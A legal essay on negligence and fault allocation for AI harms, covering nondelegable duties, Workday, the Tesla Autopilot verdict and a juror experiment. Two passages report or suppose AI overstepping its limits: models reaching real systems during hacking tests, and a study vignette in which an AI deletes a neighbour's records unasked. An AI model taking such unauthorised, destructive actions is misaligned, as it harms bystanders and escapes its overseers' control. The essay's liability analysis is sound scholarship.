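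Abungu points out that foreseeability can come up at three stages: duty, breach and proximate cause. Judges decide whether there was a duty, and juries usually decide the other two. In states such as New York, judges examine the facts closely at the duty stage, so a claim can fail before a jury hears it. Abungu imagines a case in which a hospital's AI agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the surgery list and the patient dies. The developer argues that nobody could have predicted that particular scheduling error. Abungu would have judges treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable when deciding duty. The developer could still argue to a jury that it had taken reasonable care or that its conduct wasn't a proximate cause.

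Abungu justifies this by what he calls "abstraction choices". Developers choose complex models because they perform better than simpler ones, and choose to let agents act without step-by-step control, so the unpredictability is partly their own doing. But his suggestion that developers could use more transparent models, such as decision trees, isn't realistic for many products, because a simple decision tree can't hold an open-ended conversation about medicines. It makes more sense to hold a developer responsible for releasing an unpredictable model for a dangerous use, or without supervision, than for choosing that type of model.

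Abungu's reform would also leave proximate cause unchanged, although later acts matter most at that stage. He thinks juries treat both sides fairly, yet he lists an unexpected chain of events among the reasons claims fail there. The hospital agent's developer could lose its argument before the judge and then repeat it to the jury. Gabriel Weil, whom Abungu discusses, would address this by holding developers liable at the proximate cause stage if the general risk was foreseeable, even if the specific harm was not. The pharmacy assistant might fall outside Abungu's proposal anyway, because he limits it to agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight.

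Fraser and Suzor would keep the legal test but change how courts describe the hazard. In *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025), they argue that an AI hazard is a set of social and technical conditions, not a single wrong output with a single technical cause. Those conditions include what the system lets people do, where they use it and how the organisations around it work. In the pharmacy case, the hazard was a model with a dosing fault, a pharmacy without pharmacist review and an untrained user entering weights. A person can recognise that hazard without predicting the model's exact answer.

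For example, companion chatbots, which people use for company or romance, posed foreseeable risks of emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm, even if no one could predict a particular reply. Fraser, in *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, writes that companies marketed some of these chatbots to people with mental health problems, made them available to children and offered cruel or possessive personalities. Researchers have also known since the 1960s that people become attached to even very simple conversational programs.

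Fraser and Suzor's approach suits supply chains better than a broad category such as "malfunction", because it shows what each party could have foreseen and done. It doesn't always favour the claimant. A developer that didn't know the pharmacy chain had dropped its pharmacists could argue that it knew of only part of the hazard. For this reason, *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) includes among the relevant factors whether a component supplier should have foreseen specific uses and risks. But a developer that has tested its model's answers about doses can't easily deny foreseeing that people would ask about doses.

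Some errors may be impossible to foresee even when the whole arrangement is considered. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* calls this a "foreseeability gap" and proposes basing liability on why a system failed, which would require developers to keep good records of how they built their systems. Records would help in any case, but a company might know exactly why its model failed and still have had no way to foresee the failure.

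Courts can avoid much of the argument over how to describe the harm by using the description that made the conduct careless. If the developer was careless because its model confirmed unsafe doses, the relevant harm is an unsafe dose, whatever weight the caregiver typed. The developer can't escape liability by describing the harm more narrowly than the danger it should have tested for. If no broad description of the danger would have given a careful company a reason to act differently, the developer wasn't negligent and can fairly argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

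## Duties that cannot be delegated

Under the rules on proximate cause, each party is liable for its own carelessness, which leaves a problem when a careful company relies on a careless one. Suppose the pharmacy chain had asked about dosing errors and the developer had lied. The chain could say that it chose a well-known supplier, asked the right question and had no reason to doubt the answer, which can be a good defence in an ordinary negligence case. Someone who hires an independent contractor, a person or firm in business for itself, generally isn't liable for the contractor's mistakes.

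A party is usually not liable for its contractor's carelessness, but the holder of a nondelegable duty is, even if it chose the contractor with great care. The name is a little misleading, because the holder can delegate the task but not the liability. It therefore has no defence in saying that it left the work to a supplier, even if that is true and was reasonable.

### The driver and her mechanic

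In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), the Supreme Court of California held Ramona Rath liable after her brakes failed and she hit a car waiting at a traffic signal, although it accepted that she had not been careless. A mechanic had overhauled the brakes three months earlier and fitted a hydraulic hose badly, so it rubbed against a wheel until it burst. Only a mechanic could have noticed the problem. But California law required Rath to keep her brakes in good working order, and Chief Justice Roger Traynor decided that an owner can't pass that duty to a garage.

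Traynor relied on two rules in the *Second Restatement* that make a person who hires a contractor liable for the contractor's carelessness. Section 423 covers activities that threaten death or serious injury unless someone maintains the equipment carefully, and section 424 covers safety precautions that a statute or regulation requires. Traynor thought this liability fair because the owner benefits most from the car, chooses the mechanic and can demand an indemnity from him. He also considered the owner's insurance a proper cost of driving.

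The injured driver had also asked for strict liability, under which Rath would have to pay even if nobody had been careless. Traynor refused, asking who would be strictly liable to whom if one car's faulty brakes and another's broken stoplight together caused a crash. The same difficulty arises when several AI products in a supply chain fail together.

The difference between the two kinds of liability mattered in *Clark v. Dziabas* (1968), which the Supreme Court of California decided the same day. Another driver's brakes had failed because of an amateurish soldering job, and nobody knew who had done it or when. The court gave him a chance to prove that the defect was there before he bought the car and that no reasonable inspection would have revealed it. That proof would show that neither he nor his mechanics had been careless, so he would not have breached his duty, but it would not have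 helped him under strict liability.

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for a wrong its employee commits at work, even if the employer broke no duty of its own. By contrast, the holder of a nondelegable duty breaks its own duty when its contractor is careless.

| Basis of liability | What the claim requires | Who would be liable for bad brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The defendant was careless | A driver who ignored a warning light |
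| Vicarious liability | An employee, or someone in a similar position, committed a wrong | A garage whose employee fitted the hose badly |
| Nondelegable duty | The defendant, or someone it engaged to perform the duty, was careless | A driver whose garage fitted the hose badly |
| Strict liability | The harm is of a kind the rule covers, whether or not anyone was careless | Any driver whose brakes failed, under the rule Traynor rejected |

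### The swimming lesson

The leading English case is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). A ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. She alleged that the swimming teacher and the lifeguard had been negligent. An independent contractor had supplied them both, and neither worked for the council that ran the school.

Lord Sumption admitted that English law had no single theory of when nondelegable duties arise. Some cases concern hazardous work or dangers on the highway. In the others, he found five features:

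1. The claimant is unusually vulnerable or relies on the defendant for protection, as patients and children do.
2. An existing relationship places the claimant in the defendant's custody, charge or care, so that the defendant has taken on a positive duty to protect her.
3. The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs that duty.
4. The defendant has delegated a function that is an integral part of the duty, and the contractor exercises the defendant's care and control of the claimant while performing it.
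5. The contractor was careless in performing that function, not in some side matter.

On the facts she alleged, the girl's case had all five features, so the council would be liable if the teacher or lifeguard had been careless.

Lady Hale explained the result with three imaginary girls, each hurt in a carelessly run swimming lesson. Amelia's private school has promised by contract that somebody will take care of her. Belinda's school employs its own swimming teachers and is vicariously liable for them. Clara's school hires a contractor. Without a nondelegable duty, only Clara couldn't sue her school, and Lady Hale thought ordinary people would find that hard to understand.

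Lord Sumption also wanted to stop the exception "from eating up the rule". A school that only has to arrange transport isn't liable for a taxi firm's carelessness. In an earlier case he approved, a hospital sent a tissue sample to an outside laboratory but wasn't liable for the laboratory's mistake, because it wasn't treating the patient.

### A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement on AI harms discussed vicarious liability but not nondelegable duties, as Mills & Reeve point out. The taskforce concluded, in both the draft and the final version, that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI. Mishcon de Reya explain that this is because vicarious liability requires another legal person to be liable, and an AI isn't one. A hospital can still be vicariously liable for a doctor who uses an AI tool carelessly.

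That would leave patients worse off whenever a hospital replaced a doctor with software, much as Clara would be worse off than Belinda. The final statement addresses this with the example of an NHS trust, a body that runs public hospitals in England. The trust buys an AI diagnostic tool, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer because, according to *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has taken on. The trust may then seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 act, but *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) adds that the contract between them may limit or rule out that claim.

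This result is attractive, but an older case makes it less certain. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills Ltd* (1959), an employee was injured by a metal tool that a reputable manufacturer had negligently made too hard. The House of Lords held that the employer, which could not reasonably have discovered the defect, wasn't liable. Viscount Simonds agreed that an employer can't escape its duty by hiring someone else to perform it, but he denied that a manufacturer selling tools on the open market was performing the employer's duty. Parliament changed the rule for employees in 1969 by making employers liable for defects in work equipment that are a third party's fault, but that act doesn't cover patients.

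An NHS trust could likewise argue that it bought a tool and delegated nothing. The argument is good for software that sharpens an image, since a doctor still makes the diagnosis. It is much weaker for a service that reads the scan on the supplier's computers and reports that there is no tumour, because that service is doing a radiologist's job. The supplier never has the patient in its care in any ordinary sense, so Lord Sumption's fourth feature is awkward to apply. But a radiologist who reads scans from another city never meets the patient either, and few people would think this frees the hospital of its duty.

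### Whether a wrong answer is enough

Lawyers who have summarised the taskforce's statement agree that the trust can be liable without being careless itself. A&O Shearman write that it can be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The trust is not liable for every wrong answer, however, because Lord Sumption's fifth feature requires the contractor to have been negligent. Similarly, the driver in *Clark* could defend himself by proving that nobody had been negligent.

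Suppose a developer carefully tests a tool that misses 20 cancers in every 1,000, while good radiologists miss 40. One of the 20 patients sues the hospital. The tool made a mistake, but nobody was careless in building, choosing or using it, so the claim should fail. Now suppose the developer knew that the tool missed 200 in every 1,000 on one brand of scanner and told nobody. A patient whose cancer the tool missed on that scanner has a good claim against the hospital, even if the hospital could not have discovered the problem.

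Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) considers a doctor who reasonably relies on a tool that turns out to be wrong. The defendant will argue that there was no breach of duty, and the patient may have to pursue the tool's developer or supplier. This is right if the patient's only complaint is about the doctor, but if the developer was careless and the hospital's duty was nondelegable, the patient can still sue the hospital.

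A court could go further and judge the tool's answer as if a person had given it. If a human radiologist would have been negligent to miss the tumour, the hospital would be liable, whatever the developer had done. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott proposed a test of this kind in "The Reasonable Computer" (2018). The test would treat patients equally, whether software or staff read their scans. Lord Sumption's argument gives it some support. He pointed out that schools had until recently used employees for most of the work they now give to contractors, and had been vicariously liable for those employees.

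But a machine can't be careless in the way a person can, so this would be a new rule rather than an application of *Woodland*. It would also make a hospital pay for some mistakes that nobody could reasonably have prevented. For example, a tool with a better overall record than any doctor may still miss a tumour that every doctor would have seen.

The burden of proof may matter more in practice. In *Clark*, the driver had broken a safety law, so he had to prove that neither he nor his mechanics had been negligent, and the injured couple didn't have to find out who had done the soldering. A similar rule for AI would help patients a great deal, since the developer usually holds the records. English law has no such general rule for nondelegable duties, though judges can draw inferences from missing records.

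### Duties to strangers

Most of Lord Sumption's five features depend on a relationship from before the accident. A passer-by hit by a delivery robot has no such relationship with the shop that sent it. In England she would have to rely on the older cases about hazards, and Lord Sumption thought many of these drew arbitrary distinctions between ordinary and extraordinary dangers. He also said that whether a nondelegable duty exists can't depend simply on how risky an activity is.

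American law protects strangers more readily. Rath, for example, had never met the driver she hit. Traynor listed other duties that California courts had found nondelegable, including a landowner's duty to keep property reasonably safe and a general contractor's duty to construct a building safely. Under § 416 of the *Second Restatement*, someone who hires a contractor for work that will endanger people unless the contractor takes special precautions is liable if the contractor fails to take them.

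A developer could therefore owe a nondelegable duty, but it would mainly cover the work of firms the developer hires. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, the company's models reached real computer systems during tests in environments that Irregular had built for it. Suppose that in a similar test a model shut down a hospital's equipment and a patient died. The family could argue that testing a model's hacking skills is dangerous unless the test environment is isolated, and that the developer is liable if its contractor failed to isolate it. Section 416 covers physical harm, so it would probably not help a company that had lost only money or data.

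The same reasoning doesn't make a developer liable for its customers' carelessness. When the pharmacy chain removed its pharmacists, it was running its own business with a model it had bought, not doing the developer's work. A patient who wants to hold the developer liable therefore has to show that the developer was itself careless, or rely on some other rule.

That could change if governments required developers to obtain licences. Section 428 makes a business liable for its contractors' negligence when it carries on a dangerous activity that requires a franchise from a public authority. A court might decide that a licence to release certain models was similar to such a franchise. Even then, the section would make a developer liable only for contractors it employed, such as a firm that tested its safeguards.

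### Small deployers and large developers

The legal scholar Glanville Williams criticised nondelegable duties in a 1956 article. He thought only the person at fault should be liable, and that contractors were often far wealthier than the people who hired them. Lady Hale replied in *Woodland* that large organisations now outsource their responsibilities to much poorer contractors, who may have little or no insurance.

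Williams's description often fits AI supply chains better. A care home with 20 residents may buy an assistant that runs on a model from one of the richest companies in the world. If the developer's carelessness injures a resident and the care home is liable but can't pay, the duty does little to help her. She can still sue the developer, because a nondelegable duty adds a defendant without removing one. But the developer may be in another country, and she would have to prove how it built and tested its model.

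Traynor's reasons also apply poorly to a small deployer. Rath could choose among garages and ask for an indemnity, but a care home may have only a few models to choose from, all on terms it can't negotiate. Insurance would help, but Clyde & Co warn of "silent AI", where a policy neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes losses from AI.

A deployer may also be unable to recover what it has paid. Under the 1978 act, it can claim only from someone else who is liable for the same damage. The developer of a general-purpose model may not be liable if it owed no duty of care because the use was unforeseeable. Yet Lord Sumption quoted with approval an earlier judge's view that a hospital can be liable for a staff member's careless act even if that person owed the patient no duty. If a court applied this view to suppliers, a hospital could be liable for a developer's careless work and have no claim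 against the developer.

### The case against extending the doctrine

The main objection to nondelegable duties is that they are unfair. A hospital that chose its tool carefully and trained its staff has done everything we could reasonably expect, so it is not morally to blame. Lord Sumption himself called these duties "inconsistent with the fault-based principles" of negligence law. Reed and colleagues object to putting the whole burden of regulation on one party for a similar reason.

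This objection shows that the hospital isn't to blame, but not that the patient should bear the loss. She is at least as innocent as the hospital and had even less control. The hospital chose to use the tool, benefited from it and could have asked for an indemnity. It can be liable under a nondelegable duty without having behaved badly, as Rath was.

A better objection is that the doctrine could weaken the developer's reasons to be careful. If patients routinely sue hospitals, and hospitals can't recover from developers, then developers pay nothing for faults they are best able to fix. Hospitals might also avoid useful tools. But the taskforce suggests that a radiologist could be negligent for failing to use a system that is very good at finding tumours. A hospital might then face claims for not using a tool as well as for hidden defects in one it bought.

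These worries are a reason to limit the doctrine and make contribution claims workable, but not to abandon the doctrine. A nondelegable duty is easiest to defend where an organisation has taken dependent people into its care and uses AI for part of that care, and much harder to defend for every business that buys software. A café that uses a language model for bookings, for example, has not promised to protect anyone in the way a hospital has.

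### Senior managers in UK finance

Financial regulation reaches a similar result by holding individual managers responsible. In Britain, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires banks and many other financial firms to assign each main area of the business to a particular senior manager. If the firm breaks the rules in that area, regulators can penalise the manager, but they must show that he or she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

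A manager can't avoid responsibility just by saying that a supplier was doing the work. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform that a sister company had built, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. It found that he had not done enough to make sure TSB supervised the supplier and checked that it was ready.

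The rule is weaker than a nondelegable duty, because a manager who took reasonable steps is safe even if the supplier was careless. It also doesn't compensate customers. Its advantage is that the firm has to decide who is responsible before anything goes wrong, much as Thompson recommended for organisations where many people contribute to a decision.

AI agents may make "reasonable steps" harder to define. Reed and colleagues cite the Mills Review, a 2026 report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which warned that delegating work to AI agents could leave the regulator unable to say who was responsible. A manager can't supervise every decision an agent makes, but she can decide which decisions it may make, what evidence the supplier must provide and when someone has to stop it. A regulator can then judge whether she chose sensibly.

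### *Mobley v. Workday*

A nondelegable duty stops a customer from passing liability to its supplier. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, tests whether a supplier can also be liable for a task its customers gave it. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley and other applicants allege that the software discriminated against them because of race, age, disability or sex.

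American employment discrimination laws apply to employers and their agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims against Workday to continue on the theory that the company acted as its customers' agent. She found it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. The law firm Seyfarth noted that the federal agency that enforces those laws had supported the agent theory.

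Workday later argued that its liability under California's discrimination law had to depend on its customers' liability. Lin rejected this in June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she relied on a 2023 decision of the state's highest court, under which an agent is directly liable for its own actions on an employer's behalf. The applicants therefore don't have to show first that a particular employer broke the law.

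Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes a court filing in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor" and denies making any of the disputed hiring decisions. Workday also says that two companies built the three features at issue and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. On 10 November 2026, it asked the court not to let applicants sue as a class and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. A hearing on the class action is due in March 2027, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

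No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Workday may be right that its customers' settings differ too much for a single class action, but that argument concerns how to try the claims and doesn't show that a vendor can never be liable. If an employer lets software reject applicants before any person sees them, it is hard to accept that the vendor only supplied a tool.

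The agent theory is of limited use as a model for other cases because it depends on statutes that mention agents, and ordinary negligence law has no equivalent rule making every supplier its customer's agent. But it does show that delegation can make a second party liable without releasing the first. The employer remains liable for its hiring, and the vendor may be liable as well.

### The pharmacy chain's duty

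In the original pharmacy case, the patient hardly needs a nondelegable duty, because the pharmacy chain was probably careless in removing its pharmacists, and that carelessness is enough to make it liable. The doctrine matters if the chain was careful. Suppose it kept pharmacists to review unusual prescriptions and asked the developer about dosing errors, but the developer lied. This patient's prescription looked routine, so no pharmacist saw it.

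In the United States, the patient's best argument would be § 424. If state law required the pharmacy to check doses and the pharmacy used the assistant to do so, that section would make it liable for a contractor's carelessness in providing the check. If the law required a *pharmacist* to check, the pharmacy would have broken the law by using the assistant alone, and the patient would have a simpler claim.

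In England, the patient's case would have to meet all five features. She depends on the pharmacy and has no say in how it checks doses. The pharmacy would find the fifth feature hardest to dispute, because the developer concealed a known fault. It would find the second easiest to dispute, because someone collecting medicine isn't in a pharmacy's care as a patient is in a hospital's. But the Court of Appeal has taken a fairly broad view of care. In *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), it held that the owner of a dental practice owed a nondelegable duty to a patient whom self-employed dentists had treated. A pharmacy that advises a patient individually on her dose is closer to that practice than one that only hands over the medicine. Her claim would be harder still if she had never been the pharmacy's customer and only the caregiver had used the assistant.

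The chain could also reply that it had bought a product and delegated nothing, like the employer who bought a metal tool in *Davie*. But the model answered individual patients' dosing questions on the chain's behalf, in place of a pharmacist, and that looks more like delegated work than buying a tool does.

The duty would not make the companies in the chain liable for the caregiver's carelessness, because she was never their contractor. If she worked for a home care agency, the agency would ordinarily be vicariously liable for her carelessness in typing the wrong weight. If she was the patient's daughter, no one else would be liable for it.

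If the duty applied, the chain would owe the patient the full $100,000 for the developer's carelessness, even though the developer was the one that had lied. The chain could then try to recover the money from the developer, subject to their contract and the rules on sharing a loss.

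## Dividing a loss among several parties at fault

Suppose a court finds the developer, the pharmacy chain and the caregiver all liable for the patient's $100,000 loss. The court must then decide how much each of them owes her, and who bears the unpaid share if one of them has no money. American states have different rules for this, and some make it much more profitable to blame somebody else.

### Comparative fault

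In most American negligence cases, the jury gives each party a percentage of the fault, and the percentages add up to 100. Under the *Third Restatement*, jurors consider how each party behaved, including whether it knew about the risk, and how strong the causal connection between its conduct and the harm was. They have no formula for setting the percentages. Suppose the jury in the pharmacy case assigns 40% to the developer, 40% to the chain and 20% to the caregiver, who has no money.

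Fault percentages have a fixed total, unlike moral blame, so a developer can reduce its share by ten points if it persuades the jury to assign those points to the caregiver instead.

An injured person's own carelessness can also reduce or eliminate what she recovers. Under *comparative negligence*, a patient who was 10% at fault would recover $90,000 of a $100,000 loss. Under *contributory negligence*, which survives in Maryland and a few other states, she would recover nothing. Many states reduce recovery in proportion to fault but bar it entirely at a cut-off, often 50%, so a patient who was 49% at fault would recover $51,000 and one who was 50% at fault would recover nothing. The patient in the pharmacy case was not careless, so none of these rules reduces her claim.

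### Several liability and joint and several liability

Under *several liability*, each party owes only its own share. The developer and the chain each pay $40,000. The caregiver owes $20,000 but can't pay it, so the patient recovers $80,000.

Under *joint and several liability*, the patient can collect the whole $100,000 from any liable party. If she collects it from the chain, the chain can claim *contribution* from the developer. If the chain recovers only the developer's own 40%, it ends up paying $60,000, which covers its own share and all of the caregiver's.

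Many states avoid that result by *reallocation*, which divides an uncollectible share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. If a fraction *u* of the fault belongs to people who can't pay, a party with share *s* ends up with

*s*/(1 − *u*).

For the developer and the chain, that is 0.4/0.8, or half each. The chain recovers $50,000 from the developer, so each company ends up paying $50,000.

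The method of dividing a missing share matters more when the remaining parties' shares are unequal. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, cite a California case, *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), in which the solvent parties had 10% and 40% of the fault. Splitting the missing 50% equally would have left them with 35% and 65%. The court divided it in proportion to their fault, leaving them with 20% and 80%. If the injured person was also at fault, some courts make her absorb part of the missing share as well.

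| Rule | Patient receives | Developer ends up paying | Chain ends up paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $80,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Joint and several, with no reallocation (patient collects from the chain) | $100,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several, with reallocation | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Joint and several only for a party with at least 51% of the fault | $80,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

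Connecticut and Oregon start from several liability but reallocate uncollectible shares. In such a state, the patient could receive $50,000 from each company, and neither would have to pay the full amount first and then seek the other's share.

The caregiver's employment could matter as much as any of these rules. If she worked for a home care agency, the agency would be vicariously liable for her 20%, and the patient would recover everything even under several liability. An employee's share can also push an employer over the threshold for joint and several liability. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania court added an employee's 19% to the employer's own 45%, and the employer became jointly and severally liable because the total of 64% was above the state's 60% threshold.

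### When the developer has an indemnity or can't be sued

If the chain has promised to indemnify the developer, the patient still receives $100,000 under joint and several liability, but the chain ultimately pays all of it. Under several liability she receives $80,000, and the developer pays its $40,000 and then recovers it from the chain.

If the chain goes bankrupt, the patient can collect $100,000 from the developer under joint and several liability, but only $40,000 under several liability.

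Now suppose that the chain is solvent but the patient can't sue the developer, perhaps because it is in another country. Under joint and several liability, the chain pays $100,000 and bears the whole loss. Under several liability, the result depends on whether the jury may assign fault to somebody who isn't in the case:

- If it may, the developer keeps its 40%, and the patient receives only the chain's $40,000.
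- If it may not, the jury divides the fault between the chain and the caregiver. If it keeps them at two to one, the chain owes two-thirds, or $66,667.

Under several liability that counts absent parties, a defendant can therefore cut the patient's compensation by blaming someone she can't sue. Each percentage point of fault shifted to the absent developer reduces what the defendants owe, and what the patient receives, by $1,000. Florida allows this. In *Fabre v. Marin* (1993), a woman was hurt in a crash while her husband was driving. The jury found him half to blame, though he wasn't a defendant, and the Florida Supreme Court held that the other driver owed only half of her damages for pain and similar losses. In Oregon, by contrast, jurors are told not to compare a defendant's fault with that of anyone who is immune or outside the court's jurisdiction.

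A nondelegable duty would help the patient here. If the chain were liable for the developer's carelessness, it would probably owe the developer's share as well as its own, and she would receive $80,000.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

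Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla. They argued that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on that road, did too little to make them pay attention, and didn't design it to brake for obstacles outside the car's lane. Tesla (2025) replied that McGee alone caused the crash. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he wouldn't have crashed if he had been paying attention.

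In August 2025, a federal jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued Angulo's loss at $70 million, so Tesla owed him $23.1 million. Tesla also owed Benavides's estate $19.5 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to CBT News, and Angulo could recover the other $46.9 million of his loss only as far as that settlement covered it. Tesla might have owed much more before 2006, when Florida abolished most joint and several liability.

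Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver may not persuade juries. In this case, the strategy didn't clear the company of liability, but it cut the compensatory damages Tesla owed by two-thirds.

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. McGee's share of the fault could reduce that sum too. Tesla argues that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation Tesla itself owes, which would make the cap about $128 million. If the cap were based on the plaintiffs' full losses instead, it would be roughly $387 million, well above the award.

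Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She said the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

Four business groups supporting Tesla argue in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the verdict would turn manufacturers into insurers against reckless customers, and that companies would respond by leaving out new safety features. But an insurer would have owed the whole loss, and Tesla owes a third of it. The argument is stronger against the punitive damages, which are nearly five times the compensation. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that Florida law doesn't allow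 punitive damages when somebody else was mainly at fault. The appeal may depend on a separate question, whether the car was defective.

### What jurors do with the AI's share of the blame

An AI system isn't a legal person, so a jury can't give it a percentage. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know where the blame goes when people would have liked to put some of it on the AI. They recruited 199 American adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked each of them to judge two of four invented cases. That produced 398 sets of answers. The victim lost $100,000 in each case:

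- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan clones an influencer's voice with several tools and posts the recordings. A scammer uses one to trick her husband into paying a ransom.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man gives a friend an AI diet plan and adds his own advice to fast. The friend ignores the plan's warning about kidney disease and ends up in hospital.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system. The company trains the system on it, strangers extract long passages, and the publisher cancels the book deal.
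- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asks an AI system to speed up his website. It deletes a neighbour's business records from their shared server without asking.

The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, the participants learned two liability rules and divided the fault once more, while an on-screen calculator converted their percentages into dollars.

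In the first phase, 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. They blamed it more often where the deployer had contributed to the harm. The AI was given some blame in 40% of answers about the manuscript and 37% about the lost data, compared with 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the diet. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data because it hadn't checked with anyone. Another gave it 35%, but thought it could delete files only because the deployer's settings allowed it. People who saw more of a mind in the chatbots they used were, at most, slightly more likely to blame the AI.

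Three participants initially gave the same answers about the manuscript, assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then reassigned the AI's share in very different ways. The last two columns show what the author would recover if the editor had no money.

| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Recovery under several liability | Recovery under joint and several liability |
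|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

P167 gave the AI's entire share of the blame to the deployer. P099 increased everyone's share proportionally. P033 reduced the deployer's share and gave much more to the author and the editor.

How often blame "leaked" in this way depends on where we think the AI's blame should have gone. If the deployer should have absorbed all of it, some went to the user or the victim in 71 of 97 sets of answers (73%). It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. If everybody's share should have grown in proportion, as P099's did, the figure is 26 of 95 (27%).

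The lower figure is safer to rely on. The higher one assumes that a company should answer for everything its AI system does, a position Nguyen and colleagues don't fully commit to. Also, about a quarter of the answers that blamed the AI came from the kidnapping and diet cases, which the researchers wrote so that the deployer did not cause the harm, so giving the deployer the AI's blame there would have been odd. And since no group repeated the task with the AI still on the list, some of the changes may just be second thoughts.

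A victim's compensation falls under either liability rule when blame shifts to her, but only under several liability when it shifts to a user with no money.

### Whether jurors bend the percentages

A juror who knows the rules might adjust the percentages to help a victim. Under joint and several liability, for example, finding a rich company 1% at fault is enough to make it liable for everything the victim can recover.

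To test this, Nguyen and colleagues taught a third of the participants only comparative negligence and several liability, under which a small change in fault makes a small change in money. The others each learned one of four rules under which the money changes suddenly at a threshold. Two of these rules imposed joint and several liability, either for any fault or only from 51%. The other two barred recovery by a victim with any fault or with at least 50%. Participants who had learned about a threshold crossed it in 10 of 258 sets of answers, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had not. No single rule had a statistically clear effect, but together the four raised the rate of results that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

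Those who moved a share across a threshold and explained why usually gave a new reason unrelated to money. One raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, assuming that the company had led the editor to think his upload was safe, though this was not in the case description. Another cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% and called it "a small adjustment".

Eli Best and John Donohue's 2012 study of real verdicts had a similar result. Juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where that would bar her claim than in states where it wouldn't. The states may differ in other ways, so the study can't prove that the rule caused the difference.

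Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and cause an indivisible harm. The victim would then lose no compensation when jurors shift blame from the AI to a user who can't pay. They note that Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability, already make exceptions for harm from toxic or hazardous substances.

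They also think that jurors are unlikely to invent fault to reach a company's money, and their data give this some support. Among participants who later learned about ordinary joint and several liability, 58 sets of answers had put the deployer at 0%, and only two of those then moved it above zero. But the researchers didn't tell anyone that the user couldn't pay, so participants had less reason to assign fault to the company than a real jury might.

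The proposal's wording also needs work. It covers people who "deployed or used" the AI, so a careless caregiver with a house and some savings could owe the patient the full $100,000. A developer that only supplied the model might not be covered. The proposal also doesn't protect a victim when jurors shift blame from the AI to her.

These participants were not typical jurors. They all had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken part in at least 100 earlier Prolific studies. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 quit before finishing. The participants read a one-paragraph description of each case, heard no witnesses and didn't discuss the verdict with anyone.

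For an AI supply chain, the bigger gap is that one company was both developer and deployer in all four cases, so the experiment doesn't show how jurors would divide fault between the pharmacy chain and its developer. Nguyen and colleagues reason that separate companies could share the risk by contract. Such a contract can divide the loss between the two companies, but it doesn't compensate the patient if one of them is bankrupt.

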